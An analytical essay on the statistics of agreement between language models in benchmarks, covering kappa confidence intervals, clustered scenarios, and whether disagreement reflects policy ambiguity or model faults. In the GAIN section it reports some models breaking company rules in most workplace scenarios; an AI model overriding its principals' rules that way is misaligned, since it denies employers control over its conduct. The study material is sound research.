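Even if both models always repeated their decisions, kappa would vary with the choice of scenarios. The standard error is the typical size of this variation, and a margin of about two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval. If the researcher drew many sets of scenarios, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true value. For kappa, the approximate formula is:

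standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the constructed table of 100 return requests, observed agreement was 0.57 and chance agreement 0.32, which gave a kappa of 0.37. The standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 100) ÷ 0.68 = 0.073, so the margin is about 0.14 either way, giving an interval from 0.22 to 0.51. On the scale of Landis and Koch, that covers most of "fair" and half of "moderate". Kappa, pi and S differed by only about 0.02 for the same table, so with 100 scenarios the choice of coefficient matters less than which scenarios the researcher happened to use.

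Jacob Cohen derived this approximation, but *Beyond accuracy* (2020) notes that it was later shown to be wrong. It treats chance agreement as known exactly, although that is also estimated from the sample. The corrected formula, which Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969, gives a margin of 0.13 for this table. Cohen's approximation is good enough for planning here, but it is unreliable for small tables with a rare outcome. For the 30 office runs with a kappa of 0.14, it gives a margin of about 0.6, which mainly shows that the sample is too small.

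The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so halving it takes four times as many scenarios. With 400 independent scenarios, the margin for the constructed table would be 0.07.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, studied how much kappa varies when it measures whether two classifiers make errors on the same images. They calculated intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws as many images as the original set contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates kappa, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, and wider when the classifiers were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They recommend using at least 1,000 images.

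They then recalculated published comparisons between people and 52 image models. The main finding held up. People's errors still resembled one another's more than they resembled the models'. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. In Brain-Score, a well-known benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to the brain, any of the top ten models could have ranked second on this measure.

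Klein and colleagues also offer a way to plan a study before any data exist. They prove that if two raters have the same outcome shares, and one copies the other's answer with some probability and otherwise draws at random from those shares, kappa equals the probability of copying. To plan for a kappa of 0.4, a researcher can simulate a model that copies another on 40% of scenarios and draws at random on the rest, then repeat the simulation with different numbers of scenarios to see how much kappa varies at each. A kappa of 0.4 between real models doesn't imply that either copies the other.

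Bootstrapping the difference between two agreement values, with the same resampled scenarios for both each time, is a better way to compare them than checking whether their intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't settle whether the values differ, and if both come from the same scenarios, an unusually easy set tends to raise both. Wang illustrates the benefit with accuracy on 164 programming problems. Two models that attempted different problems would have to differ by 11 percentage points for statistical significance. If they attempted the same problems and the researcher averaged several runs, 2 to 4 points would be enough.

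### Why 400 scenarios are not 400 cases

The formula for the standard error assumes that scenarios are independent, but DRIP-R's are not. Borkakoty and colleagues wrote 40 return requests, which they call tasks, and paired each with the same ten simulated customers. If a request is easy, the models will probably agree on it for several of those customers. Another customer with the same request therefore adds less information than a new request would.

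The within-task correlation measures how similar results are for scenarios built from the same task. It is zero if they are no more alike than any other scenarios, and one if all ten always give the same result. With m scenarios per task, the effective number of scenarios is:

total scenarios ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × within-task correlation)

For a correlation of 0.5, this is 400 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 73. The correlation for DRIP-R is unknown. Borkakoty and colleagues designed the tasks so that the defensible outcomes don't depend on the customer, which makes scenarios from the same task more alike. But even repeated runs of an identical scenario often differ, which lowers the correlation.

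The effect on the 4.2% full-agreement rate is large. This table treats the effective number as the sample size, which is only a rough method:

| Within-task correlation | Effective number of scenarios | 95% interval for full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 2.5% to 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 143 | 1.6% to 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 73 | 0.9% to 11.5% |

By chance alone, all four models would agree on at most about 1.5% of scenarios. If the 400 scenarios were independent, the models' agreement would clearly be above chance. With a correlation of 0.2 the result is borderline, and with 0.5 chance could plausibly explain it. Complete disagreement provides somewhat stronger evidence. All four models chose different outcomes in 13.3% of scenarios, compared with about 23% expected by chance from the pooled outcome shares. The upper limit of the interval is about 20% with a correlation of 0.2, still below the chance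 level, but about 23% with 0.5, which makes this result borderline too.

Results within a single run can also depend on one another. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) looks for corruption in simulated governments run by language models. Each run contains many segments, but because these influence one another, the paper counts the whole run as one observation when computing intervals. In one setting, seven of eight runs by GPT-5-mini showed a particular kind of problem, a rate of 87.5% with an interval from 47.3% to 99.7%. Counting each segment as an independent case would have made the interval much narrower, even though there would still be only eight runs.

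### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap can allow for this dependence if it resamples tasks instead of scenarios. For DRIP-R, it would draw 40 tasks with replacement, include all ten of a task's scenarios each time that task was drawn, and recalculate the agreement measure. This works for kappa, alpha and the full-agreement rate, and doesn't require guessing the within-task correlation. To draw conclusions about customers other than the ten in the benchmark, a researcher would have to resample the customers as well.

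Borkakoty and colleagues bootstrapped their average evaluation scores by resampling individual scenarios. The intervals extended at most 0.09 points either side of the average on a five-point scale. They may be too narrow for conclusions about other return requests, because this resampling treats ten customers with the same request as ten separate cases.

*DelegationBench* has a similar weakness. It reports an alpha of 0.635 among the ten models, with an interval from 0.570 to 0.694, based on each model's most common decision over five trials. The bootstrap resampled the 156 scenarios individually, although 96 of them form pairs that differ in a single feature and another 16 are paraphrases. Resampling related scenarios together would probably give a wider interval. The paper does resample whole pairs when it estimates how much a feature, such as whether an action can be undone, affects the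 models' decisions.

Resampling tasks doesn't help when there are very few of them. In DRIP-R, only two tasks have semantic ambiguity as their main type, meaning that the meaning of a sentence depends on its context. A bootstrap of two tasks can only draw the first twice, the second twice, or one of each, so repeating it can't show how a third task would have turned out.

Borkakoty and colleagues warn that they have too little data on semantic ambiguity for a reliable estimate. Their margins of error for it are 17 to 33 percentage points, against 11 to 14 for the other types. Semantic ambiguity has the highest average self-agreement of the five types, at 51.1%, but that figure comes from 18 scenarios built from two requests, so it can't show that models handle this type more consistently. Borkakoty and colleagues consider their estimates for the other four types reliable, but one of those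 types, incompleteness, is the main type for only six tasks.

Adding more customers to each task would help little. With a within-task correlation of 0.5, pairing each of the 40 tasks with 20 customers instead of ten would raise the effective number of scenarios from 73 to 76. Adding 40 new tasks with ten customers each would take the same number of conversations and raise the effective number to 145.

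## Does low agreement show that the policy is ambiguous?

Borkakoty and colleagues attribute the low agreement in DRIP-R mainly to policy ambiguity. Their inference holds if four premises are true:

1. Every model decided the same case on the same facts.
2. Different outcome labels stand for different decisions.
3. The low value doesn't result from the models' outcome shares or from variation between runs.
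4. The disagreement that remains comes from the policy text.

Each premise has at least one rival explanation, and a researcher can test for it with a suitable control:

| Premise | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models drew different facts out of the customer | Have every model decide from the same frozen conversation |
| 2 | Two labels describe nearly the same decision | Merge near-synonyms, then recalculate observed and chance agreement |
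| 3 | One outcome dominates, or models change their decisions between runs | Report outcome shares and self-agreement |
| 4 | Some models misread a clear rule | Add requests to which the policy gives only one answer |
| 4 | Some models lean towards generosity, others towards strictness | Rewrite the clause and keep the models |

### Which premises hold for DRIP-R

The first premise is doubtful because DRIP-R's customers hold back some facts until the agent asks, so agents may decide the same task on different facts. That can't fully explain the disagreement, though. When Borkakoty and colleagues tested their candidate tasks, apparently without any conversation, one model's answers to most of them still varied between runs.

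The second premise is also uncertain, since near-synonymous labels accounted for half of GPT-5's variation in the airline version. Merging labels for the retail requests would raise the full-agreement rate, but also chance agreement. Full refunds, partial refunds, gift-card refunds and replacements together make up about 58% of decisions. If they formed a single category, four models whose decisions were unrelated would all agree on about 11.5% of scenarios instead of 1.5%. A full-agreement rate of 12% after merging would be no better than chance, although it would look like a large improvement on 4.2%.

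As for the third premise, instability accounts for well over half of the disagreement between pairs of models. Subtracting it may remove too much, because ambiguity can itself cause instability. When two readings are equally plausible, the same model may apply different ones on different runs. A researcher would have to measure instability on clear requests as well to find out how much of it comes from the text.

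DRIP-R's retail requests are all ambiguous by design, but its airline version could have included clear ones for comparison. Borkakoty and colleagues took 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where each task has one correct result under the original policy. They replaced that policy with one derived from Ryanair's, and GPT-4.1 checked that each task now had several plausible outcomes. Running the same tasks under the original policy would have shown how much of the 47% disagreement between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 depends on the policy text, but the published results cover only the new policy.

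### The case for several defensible answers

The best evidence that the DRIP-R policy is ambiguous is its text. One clause requires returned items to have their tags attached, hygiene seals intact and original packaging, but it doesn't state whether a missing tag rules out the return or only reduces the refund. One agent can deny the request and another can grant a partial refund, both citing the same sentence. Another clause tells customers not to combine items from different orders in one return, but gives no consequence if they do.

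GPT-4.1 proposed these ambiguities, and two experts checked each one against the policy, agreeing on about 85% of them. Human annotators who never saw a model's answer also found several outcomes plausible for every request they reviewed. This evidence does not depend on whether the four models agreed. Low agreement shows, in addition, that different models reach different outcomes. But it is weak independent evidence of ambiguity, since Borkakoty and colleagues kept most of the tasks because a model's answers to them varied.

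Borkakoty and colleagues also argue from the pairwise agreement rates that ambiguity, not differences between developers, drives the disagreement. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from the same company but agreed less often than pairs from different companies did on average. This makes it unlikely that models disagree simply because different companies trained them. But two models from one company can still have different dispositions, which could also explain the disagreement.

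The decisions also weren't all equally defensible. A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored how clearly the policy justified each outcome, without assuming that only one could be right. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.81, GPT-5 3.78, GPT-OSS 3.43 and Qwen 2.70. If the models differed only in which defensible reading they chose, their averages should be close. Qwen's low score suggests that some of its disagreement with the others comes from poorly justified decisions. All four models scored lower on the decision than on their use of the policy during the conversation, so they may sometimes explain a rule correctly and then apply it badly.

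Ambiguity and disposition can also work together. The benchmark gives its agents one of five personas, from "direct", which applies the policy strictly, to "very helpful", which may bend small rules. In all four models, direct agents denied the most requests and very helpful agents the fewest. If a clause settles the matter, a strict agent and a generous one can disagree only if one of them ignores or misreads it. If the clause leaves room for two outcomes, they can disagree without either breaking a rule. That disagreement requires both the ambiguous text and the different dispositions, so neither is the sole cause, though a shop can still ask which would be easier to change.

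### The case that the models are at fault

*Not Self-Decidable* takes the opposite view of low agreement. In its experiment, four models from three companies sorted rules into those that software can check and those that need judgment. For example, software can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". The 832 conditions came from six collections, and most were parts of longer rules. The models ran at a temperature of zero and labelled each condition "decidable" or "judgment", with no third option.

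Two of the collections contain clear cases. One consists of instructions that a program can verify, and the other of open-ended questions whose answers need a judge. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99 on these collections, but 0.20 to 0.50 on 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA guidance.

This design avoids several of DRIP-R's problems. All models read the same short text, so none can obtain extra facts, and the two labels clearly differ in meaning. The clear cases show that the models understand the task. Unclear regulation doesn't obviously explain the low kappas. A rule that requires an "adequate" disclosure may be hard to apply consistently, but it should be easy to recognise as a rule that needs judgment. If so, the low kappas reflect the models' errors on a task that has correct answers.

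Low kappa has another possible source here, because the models call very different shares of the conditions decidable. *Not Self-Decidable* therefore compares each kappa with the highest value that the two models' label shares allow. Four of the six pairs reach 78% to 100% of that maximum. The published counts for GPT-4o and Llama, the pair with the lowest kappa, give this table:

| | Llama: decidable | Llama: judgment | Total |
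|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: decidable | 39 | 2 | 41 |
| GPT-4o: judgment | 106 | 84 | 190 |
| Total | 145 | 86 | 231 |

Observed agreement is 53% and chance agreement is 42%, which gives a kappa of 0.20. If all 41 conditions that GPT-4o labeled decidable had been among the 145 that Llama labeled decidable, kappa would still have been only 0.23. The observed kappa is therefore 87% of the maximum possible with these counts.

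They disagree on 108 conditions, and Llama answers "decidable" in 106 of these. They seem to apply the same distinction with different thresholds rather than contradict each other. Vague words produce the same pattern. One agent may count headphones as "unused" only up to ten minutes of testing while another allows two hours, even if both agree on which pair has had more use.

The difference in strictness between the models isn't fixed, which makes it harder to correct. On 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit, GPT-4o called 62 decidable and Llama only 48, with 47 in common, so GPT-4o was now the more permissive of the two. All four models also leaned towards "decidable" on these rules. *Not Self-Decidable* suggests that the rules look mechanical because they name data fields. For example, one forbids the agent to mark a customer's consent as logged without explicit consent. Checking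 the field is simple, but somebody still has to judge whether the consent was explicit. If that explanation is right, calling such a rule decidable is a misreading rather than a second defensible answer.

### Would real ambiguity produce shared hedging?

*Not Self-Decidable* argues that if the policy were truly ambiguous, models would hedge on the same conditions, none would lean in a particular direction, the difficulty would be spread evenly, and rewording would not change any model's answer. Instead, the models gave definite and often opposite labels, disagreed mainly on regulatory text, and sometimes changed their labels when only the wording changed.

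The absence of hedging is weak evidence that the models were confident, because the instructions forbade hedging. At a temperature of zero, even two models that each assign nearly equal probability to both labels can give opposite labels every time. Adding a third label for unclear cases, or asking for a probability, would show whether both models are uncertain.

It is also unclear why ambiguity would lower agreement on every condition. If some conditions are clear and others are borderline, people who understand them equally well should agree on the clear ones and disagree on the rest. The gap between kappas above 0.9 and kappas below 0.5 fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a defect in the models.

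Individual leanings are also consistent with an ambiguous policy, since readers can draw a vague line in different places. The models' errors also sometimes ran in the same direction. On 53 whole FINRA rules that one person sorted by hand, kappa between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but all four models erred mainly by calling fewer rules decidable than that person did.

Rewording provides better evidence against the models. *Not Self-Decidable* used another model to write paraphrases and, separately, put neutral template text around each condition without involving a model. The table gives the share of conditions on which a model contradicted its own label. The first figure in each cell is for conditions on which the four models had disagreed, and the second is for clear ones on which they had been unanimous:

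| Model | Paraphrases | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% / 6% | 33% / 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% / 8% | 44% / 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% / 8% | 13% / 10% |
| Llama | 16% / 10% | 20% / 27% |

These figures make a single label from Opus or GPT-4o on a contested condition hard to trust, but they don't show that the condition has a correct label that the model missed. A model that is close to undecided can switch labels after a slight change to the template, and we would expect models to be close to undecided on contested conditions. Instability also can't explain all the disagreement between models. Changing the template changed Llama's labels no more often on contested conditions than on clear ones, yet Llama and GPT-4o disagreed more than any other pair.

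Rerunning the models with the same instructions would not have revealed this problem. In a rerun months later with identical instructions, GPT-4o repeated 97.2% of its labels, Opus 99.0% and Llama 99.4%. High self-agreement at a temperature of zero therefore doesn't mean a decision is robust. A researcher who wants to rule out instability should also reword the request and the policy without changing their meaning.

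*Not Self-Decidable* concedes that some contested conditions are ambiguous and have no correct label. But its evidence doesn't separate these from the conditions that the models got wrong. Its advice not to rely on one model's label applies in both cases.

### Does disagreement locate faults in a written specification?

If low agreement comes from faults in the policy's text, scenarios that divide models should reveal those faults. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested this on OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

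Twelve models answered each request. Another model then scored every response on each of the two values, from 0 (strong opposition) to 6 (strong support). The measure of disagreement was the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the models. Three judge models then decided by majority vote whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied with the specification.

Zhang and colleagues were most interested in requests on which all five models failed. If five widely different responses all break the specification, the specification may not allow any acceptable response. All five models failed on 0.7% of requests with low disagreement and 9.7% of those with the highest disagreement. One cause was a conflict between the instruction to assume good intentions, which a refusal could violate, and the restrictions on risky content, which an answer could violate.

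A comparison with random requests gives a fuller picture. Each column comes from 1,000 requests, and a response counts as a failure if the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous:

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among these models |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some pass, some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Failure by all five models is almost five times as likely when disagreement is high, but it is still rare. By far the most common result is that some models pass and others fail. We would expect this if the specification gave an answer and some models didn't follow it. Disagreement therefore helps to find requests worth a closer look, but in most of those requests the models' behaviour is as plausible a cause as the specification's wording.

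The 17.9% of requests where all five models passed come closest to what DRIP-R calls policy ambiguity, because very different responses were all acceptable. In one, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to a lack of detail in the specification. The omission could also be deliberate, since a rule against dangerous instructions doesn't have to prescribe the rest of the response.

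The judges' disagreement is easier to interpret than the agents', because all three judges read the same request, response and specification. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% of 5,000 responses, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. In one case, a model explained loan decisions with a simplified example. Claude accepted the response as educational, while o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

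Zhang and colleagues read such explanations and concluded that most of the judges' disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversight. This is a good control for misreading, but it would be more convincing if people with no stake in the conclusion did it. The disagreement also affects the main result. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the share of the highest-disagreement requests on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

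### Defining ambiguity as disagreement

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, avoid the inference by making disagreement part of the definition. They call their measure DELTA. Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? The rater's score is 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" and 0.5 if the policy does neither. If x̄ is the average score over all raters, the disagreement on the case is:

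4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

The result is 0 if all agree that the policy permits the case or all agree that it prohibits it, and 1 if the average is exactly in the middle. A policy's DELTA score is the mean over all cases.

Suppose three raters score whether headphones tested for two hours can be returned, and they give 1, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the disagreement is 1. One third of it comes from the undecided rater and two thirds from the differences between raters, much like the earlier split between instability and systematic difference. DELTA thus counts indecision as a sign of ambiguity instead of subtracting it as noise.

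The disagreement score can reach its maximum of 1 even when all the raters agree. Dong and colleagues give the example of a school rule that students "cannot use AI for their homework" and a student who has an AI quiz her on the course. If every rater answers that the rule neither permits nor prohibits this, the score is again 1. That makes sense for measuring gaps in a policy, but an ordinary agreement table would show the same answers as unanimous.

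Under this definition, the score depends heavily on who the raters are. To apply DELTA cheaply, Dong and colleagues have a language model play stakeholders in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. If the simulated activist misreads a clear rule, or answers according to what she would like it to permit, the score rises as it would for an unclear one. Tests of the measure are still preliminary. Scores from simulated raters correlated well with scores from people on university speech rules, the only field where the researchers compared them.

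Dong and colleagues stress that the scores are meaningful only for comparing policies on the same cases with the same raters. Scoring DRIP-R's returns policy alone would be of little use, but the measure could properly be used to compare it with a clearer version on the same requests and with the same models.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) also defines a rule's ambiguity by how much its readers disagree, but counts only "reasonable interpreters", whose readings must rest on the text, have logical support and be free of contradictions. In principle this excludes misreadings, but the paper uses a panel of five open models and assumes that their judgments are reasonable. On 20 of 56 rules, at least one of the five disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. We can't tell how many of these dissents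 would meet the three conditions.

### One average for easy and hard cases

A policy can be ambiguous for some cases and clear for others, so a single agreement value can overstate or understate the ambiguity of a particular case. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral dilemmas, each with two possible verdicts. The models were unanimous on 79 dilemmas. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.08 on the other 21, but 0.78 across all 100, which looks like fairly good agreement.

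The contrast is so large partly because Madur sorted the dilemmas by the same verdicts used to calculate alpha. This guaranteed a value of 1 for the 79 unanimous dilemmas and a low value for the other 21. Five models that aren't unanimous can only split 4–1 or 3–2, so at most six of the ten pairs of models agree, and alpha can't exceed about 0.21, however reliable the models are. On average 5.4 pairs agreed, which implies that a single model dissented in about 15 of the 21 dilemmas. If it was the same model each time, its disposition would explain the disagreement better than the difficulty of the dilemmas would.

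A researcher could better separate disagreement caused by the policy from disagreement caused by the models by using information from outside the agreement table. For a returns policy, people could mark in advance which requests depend on an unclear clause, and the researcher could then compare agreement on those requests with agreement on the rest. Low agreement on both groups would suggest that the models are causing the disagreement.

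Madur's models had no written policy to interpret, so ambiguous rules can't explain why they disagreed. They were also fairly stable, giving the same verdict to at least nine of ten pairs of reworded dilemmas. Models would therefore probably still disagree on some cases that a policy leaves open, because they apply different standards.

In the same study, the average number of agreeing pairs on the 21 disputed dilemmas rose from 5.4 to 6.7 when the models reasoned before answering. But Madur had selected those dilemmas because the models disagreed on them without reasoning. Some of that disagreement may have been due to chance, so agreement would tend to rise on a second attempt even if reasoning had no effect. For the same reason, an experiment that tests whether a clearer policy reduces disagreement needs a new run under the old policy for comparison.

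### What happens when the rule becomes clearer

The most direct test of ambiguity is to clarify the text and see whether the models agree more. Borkakoty and colleagues ran most of this experiment. All four models handled the same 80 scenarios under three conditions: the normal policy, the policy with an added section that settled each ambiguity, and the normal policy with a strict instruction in the agent's prompt. The agent's persona and the model that played the customer stayed the same.

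The added policy section improved 14 of the 16 average scores, which covered four aspects of quality for each of four models. It also did better on average than the strict instruction, which sometimes forced a decision that contradicted the agent's own reasoning. One of the two scores that did not improve was GPT-OSS's score for policy adherence. GPT-OSS also had the lowest self-agreement, so its main problem may be something other than unclear text.

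Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that ambiguity limits the quality of decisions, but they report only quality scores, which can't show whether the four models chose the same outcome more often.

*Not Self-Decidable* did measure disagreement before and after a clarification. It compared the original instructions with a version that reworded them and with a longer version that added decision steps, rules for borderline cases and examples. The table gives the share of conditions on which the four models weren't unanimous:

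| Source of the conditions | Original instructions | Reworded | Clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 65% | 59% | 34% |
| FINRA | 52% | 55% | 32% |
| Rules for an AI agent | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| Synthetic rules | 23% | 23% | 11% |

Rewording alone made little consistent difference, while clarification nearly halved disagreement on the AI Act. The researcher had decided beforehand that a fall in disagreement of more than five percentage points would support the view that unclear instructions caused it. Disagreement fell by well over that amount in the regulatory conditions, but the rules for the AI agent did not meet the threshold. Part of the disagreement that looked like a defect in the models therefore came from their instructions.

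However, the new agreement was often wrong. On the 71 regulatory conditions where the models became unanimous, their shared label matched the reference label 57.7% of the time, up from 49.3% for their earlier majority label. Answering "decidable" every time would have been right 74.6% of the time. In 29 of the 30 errors, the models had assigned the condition to judgment. The longer instructions seem to have made the models cautious in the same way. With eight different examples in otherwise identical instructions, accuracy was 75.9%. Another model had assigned the reference labels, so these percentages are uncertain.

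He and colleagues tried two ways of reducing disagreement over rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. One kept the rule the same but gave all five models an instruction on how to interpret it, such as to read it narrowly or broadly. For the five rules with the most disagreement, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no such instruction. The text and the conversations hadn't changed, so some of the original disagreement must have come from different ways of reading the rule. The effect varied, and for one rule only a few of the twelve instructions helped.

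In the other experiment, a program rewrote the rules. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all readers give the same answer and 1 if they split evenly between yes and no. One dissenter among twelve gives 0.41. These are two of the five rules, with the average entropy over 5,000 new conversations:

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
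| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |

The drop is large, but it doesn't show that different models would agree. The twelve readers in this experiment were all the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, each given a different instruction on how to interpret the rule.

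The change to the rule on torture may also explain why disagreement fell so far. The conversations came from ordinary chatbot use, and probably few of them had anything to do with torture. It is unclear whether a recipe complies with a duty to "oppose" torture, but a recipe obviously doesn't promote torture. The revision may mostly have removed disagreement about irrelevant conversations, while readers could still disagree about the few where the rule matters. The revision also changes what the rule requires, because the original demands opposition and the new version only forbids support, so an agent could comply by staying silent. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals nevertheless saw no substantial change in meaning.

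A drop in disagreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the old policy was ambiguous. A shop could get perfect agreement just by telling its agents to refund everything. A better experiment would clarify the same clause in two opposite ways. One version could define headphones tested for up to a day as unused, and the other could define any opened pair as used. If the models mostly agree on a refund under the first and on a denial under the second, they can follow a clear rule regardless of any bias toward refunds or denials, and the original wording had left the outcome open. If they still disagree under both, the disagreement comes mainly from the models. A third version, equally long but without a definition, would show whether drawing attention to the clause affects agreement by itself.

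The existing DRIP-R experiment could provide part of the answer. It has outcomes from all four models on 80 scenarios, with and without the clarified policy, so calculating the full-agreement rates would require no new conversations. At the benchmark's overall rate of 4.2%, all four models would agree on about three of the 80 scenarios under the normal policy. A rise to 16 or more under the clarified policy would be easy to detect.

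## Comparing models' disagreement with people's

If trained staff applying the same returns policy also disagree on outcomes, low agreement among models is less likely to be a problem specific to models. A human baseline shows how much agreement a shop could expect from the staff the models would replace. It can't show what causes the disagreement, because people also misread rules and lean towards generosity or strictness.

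### Seven people and a clear rule

Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) collected such a baseline in *GAIN* for 1,200 short workplace scenarios. Each describes a business goal, a company rule and a situation in which the two conflict. In one, a large customer will cancel its subscription unless the firm builds an extra feature, but the firm's rule forbids custom features. The reader must choose whether to comply with the rule, deviate from it or escalate to a superior. Seven crowdworkers judged each scenario, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11. Chance agreement, calculated from the published shares of the three choices, is roughly 40%, so two people made the same choice a little under half the time.

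Kawarada and colleagues interpret the low alpha as support for their design, because it suggests that the scenarios are real dilemmas without a single correct answer. They have some grounds for ruling out carelessness and confusion as causes, since they excluded workers who failed attention checks, and three other people rated the scenarios' clarity at an average of 4.23 out of 5.

But if the scenarios are clear, the disagreement can't come from ambiguity in the policy. A ban on custom features has an obvious meaning, yet people still differ over whether to obey it. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that a policy is ambiguous, whether it is among people or models.

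The low alpha also does not show that every choice was defensible. The 1,200 scenarios consist of 200 basic ones and five variants of each. Every variant adds a reason to break the rule, such as an executive's private instruction or a bonus for the employee. People broke the rule in 10.9% of the basic scenarios and in 20.1% of those with a personal incentive, although a bonus for the employee does little to make breaking the rule better for the company. The workers were also members of the public who had some job experience but no training in these rules and nothing to lose by breaking them.

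Seven models received the same text and instructions. In the basic scenarios, people complied 71.8% of the time. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a small version of GPT-OSS complied at similar rates, from 65% to 71%. Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 broke the rule in 68% to 76% of cases, and GPT-4.1-mini escalated 79.8% of cases.

Kawarada and colleagues report no agreement value for the models, but these shares limit how high it can be. GPT-5 escalated 31.3% of the basic scenarios and complied in at least 65%, so it broke the rule in at most 3.7%. The three rule-breaking models each complied or escalated in at most 32%. So GPT-5 could have made the same choice as any one of them in at most about 36% of the basic scenarios. Because most people comply, two randomly chosen people would match in about 56% even if their choices had nothing to do with the scenario. Some pairs of models therefore differ far more than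 two typical people do.

A model's difference from people isn't always a defect. When a bonus was at stake, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS broke the rule in only 0.6% to 4% of scenarios, and most employers would prefer that to the human rate.

Similar outcome shares don't imply similar decisions either. Kawarada and colleagues find that advanced models often mirror people. Their measure compares how often models and people choose each option, and equals 1 when the shares are identical. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the basic scenarios in the four business areas. A program that ignored the scenarios and chose at random in the human proportions would score almost exactly 1.

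### When annotators can tick several outcomes

The human data in DRIP-R have a different form. For ten of the 40 return requests, annotators ticked every outcome that an agent might plausibly choose. Borkakoty and colleagues mention two annotators in one place and three in another. A request had 4.1 plausible outcomes on average. The annotators ticked exactly the same outcomes only 10% of the time, and the average overlap between their sets was 0.46, by this formula:

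overlap = outcomes that both ticked ÷ outcomes that at least one ticked

Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that the annotators diverged as strongly as the models did, but these figures can't support that comparison. Annotators could choose 127 different sets from the seven outcomes, so they were much less likely to match exactly than to agree on one outcome. If two annotators each ticked four outcomes at random, their sets would be identical 3% of the time and the overlap would average 0.42. If each ticked three, the overlap would average 0.30. An exact agreement of 0.10 is therefore well above chance in the four-outcome case, while an overlap of 0.46 is only slightly above it.

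Neither figure shows which outcome each annotator would have chosen. Suppose one annotator ticks full refund and escalation, and another ticks full refund and denial. Their sets differ and overlap by a third, but both might give the customer a full refund. Two annotators who tick the same four outcomes might also each prefer a different one.

The same difficulty affects the pairwise agreement rates that Borkakoty and colleagues give for three requests. People agreed far less than models about the home goods from several orders, but the rates were close for three items from separate sellers (25% for people, 33% for models) and for the discounted T-shirts (12% for people, 10% for models). A low rate for people may mean only that they ticked many outcomes.

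Some ticks may also reflect missing facts. The annotators read a fixed description and were told to reason conditionally rather than assume anything it left out. An annotator might therefore tick both "full refund" and "denial" because the description doesn't mention whether a seal is intact, which an agent could ask the customer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes tasks that lack context from tasks that rest on a poorly defined concept. Asking the customer can supply missing context, but it can't settle the meaning of a vague term such as "unused".

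### Forcing one answer

An agent has to choose one outcome even if it would accept several. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this forced choice affects agreement when people and judge models label the same items. The paper models a rater as having a set of answers that seem reasonable and picking one of them with certain probabilities. Two raters can have the same set but pick from it with different probabilities.

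Suppose that people and models all consider both a refund and a denial acceptable for a request. People pick the refund 80% of the time and models pick it 20% of the time. A person and a model then choose the same outcome with this probability:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Two people agree 68% of the time, and so do two models. If every request were like this one, kappa between a person and a model would be 0. A researcher would see a sharp divide between people and models, although the two groups agree completely on what the policy allows.

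The more outcomes raters accept, the lower their agreement can be. Raters who accept the same four outcomes and choose evenly among them agree 25% of the time. Pairs of models from different developers agreed on 26.7% of the DRIP-R subsample, so that figure alone doesn't rule out full agreement about which outcomes are acceptable. GPT-4.1 repeats its own outcome 69.5% of the time, so it doesn't choose evenly. But two models that accept the same outcomes and have different fixed preferences could disagree on every request.

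Forced choice can also hide disagreement. If all raters choose escalation when in doubt, they will appear to agree even if they would also accept quite different alternatives.

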